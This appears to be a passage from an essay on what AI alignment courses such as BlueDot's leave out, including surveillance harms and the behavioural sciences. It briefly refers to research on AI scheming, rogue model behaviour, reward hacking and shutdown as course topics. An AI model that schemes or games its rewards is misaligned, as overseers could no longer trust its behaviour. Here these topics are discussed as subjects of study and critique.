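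Other harms occur even when an AI system does exactly what its user intends, as when a government uses face recognition to follow its critics. Progress in alignment would not prevent such surveillance and might make it easier. Someone who learns about AI only from an alignment course could miss this kind of harm, although BlueDot's current technical course does discuss one example, coups.

Outside critics go further. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a piece in *Science*, argues that technical research alone is inadequate for both present and future dangers, and that researchers must also study the social setting in which people use AI. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which is about anti-Black racism, describes the field as "dynamic, yet insular", with its own terms and sources. It also repeats Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's argument that AI safety descends from a group of ideologies rooted in eugenics,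 including transhumanism and longtermism.

That history may explain why some people distrust the older texts, but the origin of an idea is weak evidence of what the people who use it now believe. Torres told Hendrix that many employees of AI companies reject these ideologies or don't know of the connection. The objection about missing subjects doesn't depend on the history, because a syllabus with no readings on surveillance has that gap wherever its ideas came from.

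The case for including the behavioural sciences is different, because alignment researchers already do work that resembles psychology. The commenter who wanted human values on Akash's list thought newcomers should read about what people care about, but the behavioural sciences are more immediately useful for judging experiments. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on scheming with attempts to teach language to apes about 50 years ago. According to the paper, a small, close-knit group who already expect rogue behaviour may read too much into what a model does. Psychologists have already made such mistakes and have long experience with the problem, since they too have to infer what a subject is doing from its behaviour.

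The division of labour therefore seems fair for most of AI ethics but harder to defend where the subjects overlap. An organiser could cover some of the overlap without adding a week by replacing, for instance, one of several texts on evaluations with the ape-language comparison, or one on reward hacking with a study of hiring software. BlueDot already does something similar with its pair of texts on shutdown. For harms from systems working as intended, telling newcomers clearly that the course doesn't cover them and linking to one that does would probably help more than assigning a token reading.
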